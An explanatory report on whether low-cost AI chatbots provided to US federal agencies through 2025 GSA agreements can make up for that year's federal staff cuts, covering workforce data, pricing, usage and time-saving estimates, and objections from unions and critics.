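# Can cheap AI chatbots make up for the 2025 US federal staff cuts?

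## The 2025 staff cuts and the one-dollar chatbots

In 2025 the United States government shrank its civilian workforce by about a quarter of a million people, or roughly one in nine. The same year, it arranged for its remaining staff to use commercial AI chatbots for a dollar or less per agency. Some officials argued that AI tools let the remaining staff do the work of those who left (the offset claim). Unions, former officials and outside commentators disputed this.

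The chatbots are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, and replies to requests in ordinary language. The reply might be a summary, a draft letter or computer code. Chatbots are general tools, unlike purpose-built AI systems that do one job, such as selecting tax returns for audit. A chatbot's reply can read well and still be wrong, so the dispute is often about human review, also called keeping a human in the loop, in which a person checks the output or approves an action before it takes effect.

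### How people left

The fullest account of the cuts is *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. It covers 22 of the 24 major agencies from January 2025 to January 2026. The other two, the Small Business Administration and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), gave GAO no data.

The administration cut staff in several ways at once. It froze most hiring in January 2025, with exemptions for immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, and in June 2026 the freeze still had no end date. On 28 January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, set out the Deferred Resignation Program, which let employees who agreed to resign or retire by 30 September take paid leave until then and keep their benefits. Those due to retire in the last three months of the year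 could ask to stay on the payroll until their retirement date. Agencies approved about 144,000 people for the programme in the first half of the year, and about 129,000 had left under it by early January 2026. The rest changed their minds, turned out to be ineligible, left by another route, or held posts that their agency decided it could not leave empty.

Probationary staff had less choice. They are new hires and newly appointed supervisors serving a trial period, generally of one or two years. The administration required agencies to identify the probationary staff they did not want to keep. Two federal district courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate dismissed staff, but higher courts suspended the orders. In September 2025 a California district court ruled that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire probationary staff, and the government appealed.

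Layoffs, which the government calls reductions in force, eliminate the job as well as removing the person. Courts also delayed these, and in November 2025 Congress barred new ones until 30 January 2026 and cancelled those begun since 1 October. Nearly all the layoffs that GAO counted were at the Departments of Education, Health and Human Services, and State.

| How employees left, 22 agencies | Number | Share |
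|---|---|---|
| Other retirements and resignations | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Other dismissals, including expired temporary appointments | 39,848 | 10.5% |
| Early retirement because of a layoff or reorganisation | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Dismissal during probation | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| Layoff | 6,331 | 1.7% |
| Resignation or retirement in place of dismissal or demotion | 2,235 | 0.6% |
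| Death, transfer to another agency and all else | 11,252 | 3.0% |
| Total | 377,722 | 100% |

*The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, an analysis of OPM data by the nonpartisan nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, counts 10,436 layoffs across the government, excluding those at USAID. In the previous ten years, layoffs had never exceeded 300 in a fiscal year.

The top row of the table includes ordinary retirements and resignations, some of which would have happened under any president, but this time agencies mostly did not replace the people who left. According to the Partnership for Public Service, agencies had been hiring around 250,000 people a year over the past decade, but hired 122,598 in the administration's first year. The Partnership counts 386,826 departures. With hiring at its usual level, the net loss would have been about 137,000. It was actually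 about 264,000, so close to half of the shrinkage came from reduced hiring.

### How many left

Published totals for the 2025 federal staff cuts range from 148,000 to well over 300,000. Some count everyone who left, while others subtract new hires, and the periods they cover end on different dates.

The lowest number came from the Partnership for Public Service in August 2025. It counts both voluntary and forced departures, and FedManager's *Federal Workforce Updates* dates the count to 21 July. That was too early to show the full effect. According to GAO, about 65 percent of the year's departures came in the second half, as people on deferred resignation left the payroll.

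The totals above 300,000 also count departures, but over more of the year. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, put the 2025 total at about 317,000. Bloomberg News' *Government Says Fed Workforce Down 317,000 Workers in 2025* (2025) reported that figure in December under a headline that wrongly suggests a net loss. MeriTalk reported that OPM data to November showed 322,049 departures but a net loss of nearly 220,000, with some deferred resignations still missing from the records.

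The figure of about 250,000 is net of new hires. It appears in *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. GAO counted a similar drop at the 22 agencies, from 2,268,585 employees in December 2024 to 2,012,614 in January 2026, a fall of nearly 256,000, or 11.3 percent. The net figure is better for judging whether chatbots can offset the cuts, because it measures how many fewer people there are to do the work. However, it doesn't measure the experience lost when a new hire replaces someone who left.

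OPM's records put the government-wide workforce at 2,313,216 in September 2024, excluding the Postal Service, the uniformed military, contractors and much of the intelligence community. OPM's *Workforce Changes* page, with data to September 2026, shows a net loss of 258,108 since 20 January 2025. Its *Workforce Size & Composition* page gives a current headcount of 2,017,021, about 296,000 below the September 2024 figure. The two losses are counted from dates four months apart, and OPM warns that some Defense Department components are missing from the September 2026 data, which may explain part of the difference. By either measure, most of the fall had happened by January 2026, when the headcount was 2,035,344.

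Staff losses varied widely among the agencies in GAO's data. The Department of Education lost 45.6 percent of its staff, while the Department of Homeland Security lost 0.9 percent. The Treasury, which includes the Internal Revenue Service, lost 26.1 percent, and the Social Security Administration lost 13.7 percent. By January 2026, 9,249 contact representatives, who help callers with their benefits or taxes, had left, according to the Partnership for Public Service.

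### GSAi, the in-house chatbot

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases and manages buildings for the rest of the government. It was among the agencies that shrank most. Its staff fell 36.8 percent, from 13,391 to 8,467, and it hired only 232 people during the year. The government also got its one-dollar chatbots through the GSA.

The first chatbot was GSA's own, GSAi, which about 1,500 of its staff received in March 2025 after a February pilot with about 150. The tool had been in development for months, but the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, which Elon Musk led for its first four months, sped up the release. This account comes from Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot*, a Fortune article that relies on reporting by Wired. The month before the release, GSA had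 dismissed more than 1,000 people. DOGE had also closed 18F, a GSA unit of 90 to 100 technologists and designers.

An internal memo suggested using GSAi to draft emails, prepare talking points, summarise text and write code. It also told staff not to enter personally identifiable information or nonpublic federal information, such as work products and emails internal to GSA. This severely limited its use as an office tool, since an employee could ask for help wording a reply but could not paste in the internal email that needed answering. DOGE reportedly hoped to use the chatbot later to analyse contracts and procurement data.

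One employee told Wired that GSAi was "about as good as an intern" and gave "generic and guessable answers". This is only one user's opinion, and GSAi ran on two versions of Claude 3.5 and on Meta's Llama 3.2, which were well behind the models agencies could get by late 2026.

### The August 2025 agreements

In April 2025 GSA began OneGov, a programme to negotiate software prices for the whole government at once. On 5 August 2025 it added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue that lets agencies buy at pre-negotiated prices. The nearly free offers followed within weeks.

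OpenAI's offer came first, on 6 August. Any participating executive-branch agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for a year for $1 in total, however many people it employed. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) adds that the company would allow unlimited use of its advanced models and of features such as Deep Research for a further 60 days. The offer included introductory training and a user community. OpenAI also promised not to train its models on what federal staff typed in or on the replies they got.

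Six days later GSA announced a $1 agreement with Anthropic, which covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Agencies got up to a year of Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, with technical help in adopting them. Claude for Government met the requirements of FedRAMP High, a demanding federal security standard for cloud services, so staff could use it for sensitive unclassified work. GSA announced the price as $1 per agency, though later press reports describe it as $1 per user.

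Google undercut both with its own August agreement, which offered Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency. The package includes NotebookLM, a tool for working with a user's own documents, and Veo, a video generator, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*.

In the same month, GSA launched USAi, a shared platform on which agencies can test and deploy models from several companies. Its main attraction is that GSA does much of the work needed for an "authority to operate", the formal security approval that a federal agency needs before it runs a new system and that can take months. Bracken (2026) reported in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* that USAi was free until September 2026 and that agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage.

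### The interruption of Claude

Agencies' access to Claude was interrupted during the first year. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from its purchasing catalogue the same day. The head of GSA's purchasing arm said the OneGov agreement was terminated, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). By then, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and OPM had listed it as a pilot. The Treasury was among the departments that began dropping it, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026).

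On 26 March a federal court in California paused the order. In early April GSA withdrew its February announcement and restored Anthropic's products to their previous status, after an interruption of about five weeks. Agencies that had already moved their staff to another chatbot did not have to move them back. In August a district judge ruled the government's actions unlawful (Alder, 2026, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon was still going on in late October.

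### What the tools cost now

By September 2026, all three promotional offers were due to end on the 30th of that month, and OpenAI's did. Its replacement runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 and charges by the token, a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Agencies get 50 percent off the token price, with no platform fee or minimum purchase. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. OpenAI is also waiving a monthly fee of $15 per user, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026).

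Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month, to 31 October, then also switched to charging by use, with a 40 percent discount and no minimum. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) notes that agencies had been dealing with their dependence on promotional prices. Google has kept its old price the longest. It extended its $0.47 offer in September and again in November, and the offer now ends on 28 February 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

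Under the dollar agreements, an agency paid the same however much its staff used the chatbot. Under the new pricing, an agency that tries to make up for staff cuts by giving more work to ChatGPT or Claude pays more, and the research firm Gartner, which Wilkinson cites, warns that such bills are hard to predict.

GSA credits the OneGov AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings and with expanding access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. GSA's announcement does not include a method for calculating either number. Since OneGov negotiates prices, the savings are presumably discounts on software rather than staff time. The 3.5 million is far more than the two million civilians in OPM's headcount, so GSA must be including other groups, perhaps the uniformed military. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT is lower, at just over one million government employees with access under the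 existing agreements, and it does not measure how many of them use it.

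## The officials' case that saved time can replace lost staff

Officials claimed that AI tools make government staff more productive, and also that the tools make up for the staff who have left (the offset claim). The offset claim can be false even if the first claim is true, because a tool can save every employee some time but still not enough to cover the work of those who left.

When they announced the dollar agreements, the people who arranged them made only the first claim and did not mention the staff cuts. When GSA announced the ChatGPT offer in August 2025, Josh Gruenbaum, who ran its purchasing arm, talked about productivity, efficiency and better decisions. Michael Rigas, then GSA's acting head, said that effective use of AI would help show that the United States leads the world in it. According to GSA, its administrator, Edward Forst, said in September 2026 that the new agreement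 with OpenAI would reduce administrative burden and give agencies more time to deliver results. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that staff could spend less time on "red tape and paperwork".

Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, oversees the government's technology from the White House budget office. In August 2025 he said that the administration was "100%" looking to AI to make up for the loss of thousands of employees, and called AI "the number one thing" that would help people cope with the shortages, according to Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says*. He expected AI to take over manual, repeatable tasks and gather the information people need to make decisions, so that a smaller staff could make those decisions faster.

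Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made a narrower claim that technology could make up for lost staff on 6 May 2025, three months before the dollar agreements. The transcript is in the House Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations for 2026* (2026). Representative Steny Hoyer asked whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would get new technology within three or four years that would justify having fewer staff. Bessent was confident of "substantial progress" and said that smarter IT and "this AI boom" would help the agency collect taxes. When another member asked how the Treasury would manage on a smaller budget, he said it was "not a big leap to do much more with less".

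Bessent's most concrete example was paper processing, which had cost the IRS about $450 million the year before and involved nearly 6,500 full-time staff. He aimed to bring the cost below $20 million by the end of the president's term through policy changes and automation. This would replace a lot of labour if it worked, but it has little to do with giving employees a chatbot. GAO later found that the cuts had also removed many of the people who supported the agency's AI work, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*.

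Neither man spelled out the full reasoning. For chatbots, the argument depends on four claims: the tools are cheap, staff use them, routine tasks take less time as a result, and the time saved covers the work of the people who left.

### Price, access and use

The first step was true while the dollar agreements lasted. GSA's figure of $1.4 billion saved through AI agreements applies only to this step. In April 2026, when the savings total for all OneGov agreements was $1.1 billion, a GSA spokesperson explained the method to Washington Technology (*GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov*, 2026). GSA subtracts what the agency paid from the commercial list price and multiplies the difference by the quantity bought. Where it has no transaction records, it adds savings that the vendors report.

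If GSA used the same method for the AI agreements, nearly the whole list price of a $1 chatbot counts as a saving, even if nobody uses the program and the agency would never have paid full price. The $1.4 billion works out to $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees with access.

Fewer people than that may use the tools. In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, which had provided the technology, "or availability", to about 3.4 million people, according to Government Executive's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026). By then only several thousand federal employees had used USAi, GSA's shared testing platform. That count doesn't give the total number of chatbot users either, because most staff would reach a chatbot another way.

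Usage logs are better evidence. *Learning about GSA employees' GenAI usage and support needs*, by GSA's in-house Office of Evaluation Sciences, covers the first five weeks of the agency's own chatbot, from 21 March to 25 April 2025. About 35 percent of staff tried it, and the median user entered six prompts. Only 9 percent of staff used it weekly and 2 percent at least daily. In a follow-up survey, the most common complaint was that the chatbot did not fit into existing workflows. According to FedScoop's *GSA acting head says nearly half of agency workforce is using GSAi*, Stephen Ehikian, GSA's acting head at the time, said close to half the workforce used it daily, a far higher share than the logs show for those first weeks.

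Low use was a serious weakness in the claim that AI can offset the staff cuts in spring 2025, but it is much less of one now because use has grown. In June 2026 GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said that about 70 percent of the agency's staff used AI regularly, up from about 15 percent at the start of the administration, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer reported 1.5 million daily users of its platform, GenAI.mil, out of a workforce of 3.5 million that includes the uniformed military, up from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

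### The state pilots

The evidence on time is weaker. When OpenAI announced its federal offer, it said that Pennsylvania state employees in a pilot had saved an average of about 95 minutes a day by using ChatGPT. It didn't mention that the employees had estimated this themselves. OpenAI gave a figure of 105 minutes for the same state's pilot in *Introducing OpenAI for Government*.

The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) describes how the state got its number. In the year ending in March 2025, 175 employees at 14 agencies had ChatGPT Enterprise, and 136 of them gave feedback. All had volunteered, and most were aged 35 to 54 with a postgraduate degree. The state warns that they did not represent its workforce. They filled in surveys every other week for about eight weeks and once more at the end, and some joined focus groups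 or interviews. The state did not time their work or compare them with colleagues who had no chatbot.

The 95 minutes comes from the exit survey, in which participants also estimated that they spent 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT. It is unclear whether they had already subtracted those 35 minutes from the 95. If they hadn't, the net saving was an hour.

About 30 percent of participants were "superusers", who used ChatGPT consistently for many tasks, and 18 percent used it regularly for one or two. The largest group, 48 percent, used it sporadically, and 4 percent did not use it or had stopped. With so many occasional users, an average saving of 95 minutes is hard to explain unless the superusers saved far more than that or people overestimated their savings. The state also suspected that some people who gave up on the tool had ignored its surveys, which would push the average up.

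Participants mostly used ChatGPT for writing (36 percent of reported uses), research and brainstorming (27 percent) and summarising (13 percent). These were also the tasks where it most often disappointed them. It repeatedly gave one participant legal cases that didn't exist. Participants most often corrected its output by adding detail from their own experience, and the state concluded that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for the nuance and experience employees bring".

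According to the Pennsylvania report, some participants were too busy to learn to use ChatGPT, a barrier especially relevant to an agency that has just lost staff. One, facing two weeks of extra work, thought it would probably help but had no time to work out how. However, the pilot ended before its users had Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for longer research tasks, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those the participants used, so a repeat today might show larger time savings.

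Pennsylvania did not use its result to argue for fewer staff. Governor Josh Shapiro wrote that the state would adopt such tools to improve efficiency, "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI", according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025).

North Carolina's treasurer ran a similar but smaller pilot, which OpenAI says lasted 12 weeks. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) covers 36 employees between March and June 2025. They first estimated that they saved 15 to 30 minutes a day, and by the end they estimated 30 to 60 minutes or more. Again, the sample was unrepresentative and employees reported their own savings, and OpenAI was a partner in the project.

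In individual examples from North Carolina's ChatGPT pilot, comparing two audits took 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes, and reviewing a vendor's audit request took 30 or 40 minutes instead of 90. One participant called the tool "great for doing, not for thinking". The treasurer, Brad Briner, credited the pilot with identifying millions of dollars in unclaimed property. That is a result rather than an impression of time saved, but the department did not report how much its staff would have found without ChatGPT.

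### Federal estimates

Federal estimates of time saved are mostly lower. In October 2026 Gray Barrett, a State Department official who helps prepare staff to use AI, estimated that StateChat, the department's internal chatbot, saves people about two hours a week on average (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). This is about a quarter of Pennsylvania's figure.

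The department also surveyed its users in August and September 2025 and received usable answers from 2,706 employees. Among regular users, 90 percent reported saving time. The average saving was 1.6 hours per week for each task, according to Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*. Employees chose whether to take part, and the department said the results could not support statistical inference. Regular users who saved no time blamed the quality of the answers, the time spent checking them, and poor links to their other software.

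Even two hours a week may be too high for the average user. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helped pay for StateChat, repeats the two-hour average in *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* and puts the number of users at 62,000. Together, those figures imply savings of 124,000 hours a week. Yet the fund projects savings of nearly 2 million hours for all of 2026, which is about 38,000 hours a week, or 37 minutes per user. Perhaps the two-hour average comes from people who answered a survey, while the projection covers all users. Two million hours equals about 960 full-time jobs in a workforce of 80,000.

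A saving of two hours a week is consistent with evidence from outside government. AI users in a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported saving 5.4 percent of their work time, or about 2.2 hours of a 40-hour week. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites this finding to argue that even a modest saving could help the State Department reduce backlogs and overtime.

All of these are estimates of time saved. No federal agency appears to have published a study of whether staff with a chatbot complete more work, such as deciding more claims or awarding more contracts. After an earlier trial of Google's Gemini, GSA's evaluators advised the agency to verify benefits such as time savings when it introduced future tools (Office of Evaluation Sciences, 2025). GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, was still trying to measure chatbots' value to agencies when FedScoop published *GSA touts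 federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*. The State Department's guide for other agencies recommends measuring impact through surveys and focus groups (Nextgov/FCW, *State department releases playbook for generative AI*, 2026), so more self-reported figures are likely.

The closest thing to a measurement of work comes from outside the federal workforce. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised controlled trial of a chatbot that helps caseworkers with the rules of benefit programmes such as Medicaid. The chatbot raised their accuracy by an average of 40 percent, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. This is good evidence that a chatbot can improve the quality of public service work. But the tool was built for one job, and greater accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that caseworkers handle more cases.

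### How much saved time would be enough

Neither Barbaccia nor Bessent said how much time staff would have to save. The calculation below is this report's own illustration.

If a share *c* of the staff leaves, the remaining staff must do *c*/(1−*c*) more work per person to keep output the same. After a 10 percent cut, for example, 90 people must do the work of 100, which is 11.1 percent more per person.

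Now suppose a share *u* of the remaining staff uses a chatbot, and each user saves a share *s* of the working week. A user finishes the old week's work in 1−*s* of a week, and by filling the rest of the week with more work gets *s*/(1−*s*) more done. Output recovers fully when

*u* · *s*/(1−*s*) ≥ *c*/(1−*c*)

If everyone uses the tool, the formula means that the share of time saved must be at least as large as the share of staff lost. The table applies the formula to the estimates above, assuming a 40-hour week. The middle cut, 11.3 percent, is the net fall in staff that GAO found across 22 agencies.

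| Self-reported saving per user | Share of week | Users needed, 10% cut | Users needed, 11.3% cut | Users needed, 25% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department, 2 hours a week | 5.0% | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| North Carolina, 30 minutes a day | 6.3% | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| North Carolina, 60 minutes a day | 12.5% | 78% | 89% | Not enough |
| Pennsylvania, 95 minutes a day | 19.8% | 45% | 52% | Not enough |

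"Not enough" means that output would stay below its old level even if every remaining employee used the tool. If everyone saved the State Department's two hours, that would make up for a 5 percent cut at most. With Pennsylvania's 95 minutes, making up for a 10 percent cut would require only 45 percent of the remaining staff to use the tool, which no longer looks far-fetched. If subtracting the time spent in ChatGPT reduces Pennsylvania's saving to an hour, 78 percent would have to use it. None of these estimated savings would make up for a loss as large as the Treasury's 26.1 percent, let alone the Department of Education's 45.6 percent.

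The formula favors the offset claim in several ways. For one, it assumes that all the saved time goes to the work of staff who left. The Technology Modernization Fund describes State Department teams as spending more time on analysis and building relationships, and CDC, the federal public health agency, counts 41,460 hours saved by its own chatbot as "redirected to higher-value work". Both may be good uses of the time, but neither description is about covering for departed colleagues.

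The formula also treats staff as interchangeable. Helping a lawyer draft memos faster does not get more calls about benefits answered. At the May hearing, Bessent argued against hiring many new tax collectors, saying that becoming a high-end collections agent is "something that one grows into". By the same reasoning, time saved by other staff cannot easily replace an experienced agent.

Finally, the formula assumes that users have deducted the time they spend checking the chatbot's answers. Some probably haven't, and users can't deduct the time a colleague later spends fixing an error they missed.

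Other omitted factors support the officials' case. Some of the lost work may not have been worth doing, so output may not need to recover fully. Agencies can also automate whole processes, as Bessent hoped to do with paper, and those savings don't depend on how many minutes each employee gains.

GSA is a useful test case because it lost a large share of its staff and has published a total for hours saved. Lynch said automation had freed about 400,000 hours, but did not explain how GSA counted them or over what period. He credited another 500,000 to employees who pointed out tasks the agency could drop or simplify. GSA had 4,924 fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. That many employees would work about 10.2 million hours a year. Even if all the savings came in one year, automation would make up for about 4 percent of the lost hours, and both kinds of saving together about 9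 percent.

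## Objections from unions, former officials and commentators

Several critics object to measuring the 2025 losses in working hours, because they say the government lost knowledge that saved time doesn't bring back. Unions are more worried about who decides how agencies use AI, and procurement specialists about what the tools will cost once staff depend on them.

### Knowledge that left with the staff

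Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked in the Biden administration and directs a centre on responsible technology at Brown University, said in August 2025 that it "doesn't work" to fire people with expertise and then use AI to replace "their years of knowledge and experience". He thinks AI works well in government where employees lead its introduction. If he is right, the cuts removed both expertise and people who would have found good uses for the tools. His comments appeared in the same Government Executive article as Barbaccia's offset claim, along with a milder statement from Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service. Stier wanted the government to build up its staff's technical skills to take full advantage of AI, but said the civil service "cannot be replaced by AI".

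Neither man cited a case, and there was little to cite because the dollar agreements were only weeks old. Both argued from what experienced staff do. These staff know things nobody wrote down, such as why an office treats one kind of claim differently, and a chatbot can't use knowledge that isn't in any document. They also notice errors that others miss.

*Replacing Federal Workers with Chatbots Would Be a Dystopian Nightmare* (Scientific American, 2025), by the AI researchers Asmelash Teka Hadgu and Timnit Gebru, focuses on AI errors. Its evidence comes from Whisper, an OpenAI program that turns speech into text. Researchers at four universities found that Whisper sometimes added whole sentences that nobody had spoken. One speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", and the transcript added that they were Black. Another described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and in the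 transcript the boy killed people. Hadgu and Gebru blame Whisper's design. It matches text to sound while also predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce fluent but inaccurate text. Readers could see the misspelled words and garbled phrases that older programs produced, but fluent invented text has no such visible signs of error.

They cite no failure at a federal agency. Their opening example, a Social Security chatbot that answers a question about a missing payment by cancelling all future ones, is hypothetical. Their main inference is also weak. They argue that if a general model fails at transcription, which most people find easy, it will do worse at expert work. But what is easy for people is a poor guide to what is easy for AI, and Whisper transcribes speech, which is a different job from a chatbot's. They also wrote that a "tool that supposedly does everything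 won't be able to do anything well". That claim has not held up, since OpenAI's September 2026 offer to agencies included GPT-6 Astra, a general model far more capable than any available when they wrote.

Better models weaken the objection about errors more than the objection about unwritten knowledge. They make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has found no errors in a hundred drafts will probably read the next one less carefully. Complaints about errors continued in July 2026, when Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some employees at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had reported incorrect information from claims-processing technologies (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Her account is second-hand and concerns claims tools rather than general chatbots.

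However, in the trial of a chatbot for benefits caseworkers, accuracy rose most on the hardest cases, so such a tool can supply some expertise where the rules are written down.

The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, does cite federal cases. Revolving Door Project's *The Chatbotification of the Federal Government* (2025), by Hannah Story Brown, calls the tools "feeble substitutes" for experienced civil servants. Among its examples:

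- DOGE used a faulty AI tool that misread contract amounts when it was cutting VA contracts.
- The Food and Drug Administration tried to speed up scientific review with an error-prone language model developed by the consultancy Deloitte.
- Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s "MAHA Commission" published a report with invented, AI-generated citations.

These are real examples of the problem Venkatasubramanian and Stier had in mind. Someone who knew the contracts would have questioned the amounts, and someone who knew the research would have noticed that familiar titles were missing. However, Brown doesn't show that any of these failures came from a OneGov chatbot doing the work of a person who had left, so they are better evidence that agencies use AI carelessly than that chatbots can't cover for lost staff.

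Brown's most relevant example is GSA, which gave its remaining employees a chatbot and by October 2025 was trying to rehire many of the workers it had fired. She reads this as a tacit admission that it needed them. That is plausible, but GSA hired so few people that year that either few workers returned or many of those who did had never left the payroll.

In answer to the expertise objection, Barbaccia asked how technology could make "the excellent humans that we still have" as efficient as possible. People would still make the decisions under his plan, which addresses the fear that a chatbot will decide cases by itself, but the plan doesn't replace the missing knowledge. Human review is only as good as the reviewer, and staff in Pennsylvania's pilot relied mostly on their own experience to correct ChatGPT. An agency that kept its experts could therefore benefit from the plan, while one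 that lost them would get faster drafts but have fewer people able to judge them.

Low morale may also keep the remaining staff from working faster. A commentary in Government Executive (2026) cites a Partnership for Public Service survey as evidence that the cuts left the workforce "traumatized". It also cites Gallup research that links disengaged employees to low productivity. Gallup's research covers other sectors, so the size of any effect on federal work is unknown. If low morale did reduce output, AI would have to make up for that as well as for the departures.

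### Who controls the use of AI

The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the largest federal union, objects less to the technology than to the people introducing it. Government Executive's *What the federal workforce could look like with AI government employees* (spring 2025) quotes its communications director, Andrew Huddleston, as saying that the union had no "blanket opposition" to AI. He thought the union would welcome it if agencies let AI handle routine enquiries and moved staff to harder customer service or to backlogs. But he thought it more likely that the administration would "slash huge numbers of federal workers and replace them with AI".

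In the same article, Sree Ramaswamy, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, was more hopeful. He expected that an employee who had been answering the same question a hundred times a day would move to more valuable work. He and Huddleston therefore disagreed about how managers would use AI, not about what it could do. Huddleston's evidence was the cuts themselves, and Barbaccia's "100%" five months later gave Huddleston some support. But Barbaccia was talking about coping with departures that had already happened, and he didn't say that agencies had dismissed people because AI could do their jobs.

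AFGE wants its protection in writing. AFGE's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, which predates the cuts, offers model clauses that local unions can propose to an agency. Under the first of them, both sides agree that AI will "augment, not replace" the work of the bargaining unit, meaning the employees whom the union represents. Such a promise is vague by itself, since an agency could say that a chatbot augments ten people while it leaves the posts of three others empty. Other clauses are more specific:

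- Any AI that affects working conditions starts as a one-year pilot, which the parties then evaluate for efficiency, cost, accuracy and effect on staff.
- A joint committee, with at least as many union as agency members, sees all the relevant data.
- Before contracting for a service that includes AI, the agency certifies in writing that the service covers no work "currently or last performed by" the unit's employees.

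The words "or last performed by" matter most for the claim that chatbots can offset the staff cuts, because they would cover the work of people who have left. An agency bound by this clause could not buy a chatbot to do that work. The one-year trial in the pilot clause would have used up the whole promotional year of the dollar agreements, but it would also have produced the measurements of efficiency and accuracy that agencies still lack.

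A union agreement binds an agency only if the agency signs it, and in 2025 President Trump removed much of the unions' power to make agencies negotiate. An executive order in March stripped bargaining rights from more than one million federal employees, according to the National Federation of Federal Employees (NFFE (2026)), and a second order followed later in the year. Both rely on a 1978 law that lets the president exclude agencies from collective bargaining if their main work is intelligence, investigation or national security, as The Race to the Bottom's *IRS Cancels Union Contract* explains. The unions say Trump has applied the law far beyond its purpose.

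Cancellations continued into 2026. In February OPM told the affected agencies to cancel or amend their union contracts. On 9 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department's agencies to terminate theirs. Unions representing tens of thousands of the department's civilian employees sued in July (*American Federation of Government Employees Local 1410 v. Department of Defense*, 2026). The IRS has also moved to end its contract. Doreen Greenwald, president of the National Treasury Employees Union, replied that the agency has no power to do so and that the contract remains in force (Greenwald, 2026).

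The dispute over federal workers' bargaining rights is still in the courts. In November a federal judge found that VA management had sought to "subvert" her rulings, but her order restoring bargaining rights there is on hold during an appeal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: VA is “subverting” court order in union case*). Wagner also reported that the Bureau of Prisons is appealing against rulings that stopped it from ending its union contracts. For now, many union locals have no recognised contract to which they could add an AI clause.

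Local 777 of the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers (IFPTE) represents more than 1,500 employees of the Army Corps of Engineers, which is part of Hegseth's department. In its *2026 Legislative Priority* (2026), the union asks Congress to require an assessment of the effects on the workforce before an agency deploys AI, and to favour retraining over displacement. It wants a person to have the final say in hiring, promotion, discipline and performance decisions, and it wants Congress to make clear that agencies must bargain over AI that changes working conditions. It warns of lost institutional knowledge and greater dependence on contractors, but cites no cases.

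The worry about personnel decisions has some basis. According to the Revolving Door Project, the State Department was already using StateChat in 2025 to help choose members of promotion panels.

Union members at the Corps campaigned for congressional oversight of any automation of the locks on inland waterways, and won it, according to an essay by one of them in The Jackpot's *Dangerous AI*. Their case was based on public safety, a harder argument to make against a program that drafts memos. A bill to restore bargaining rights generally has had less success. In January 2026 AFGE (2026) did not expect the Senate to consider it as a separate measure, and was looking for ways to attach it to the annual defence bill.

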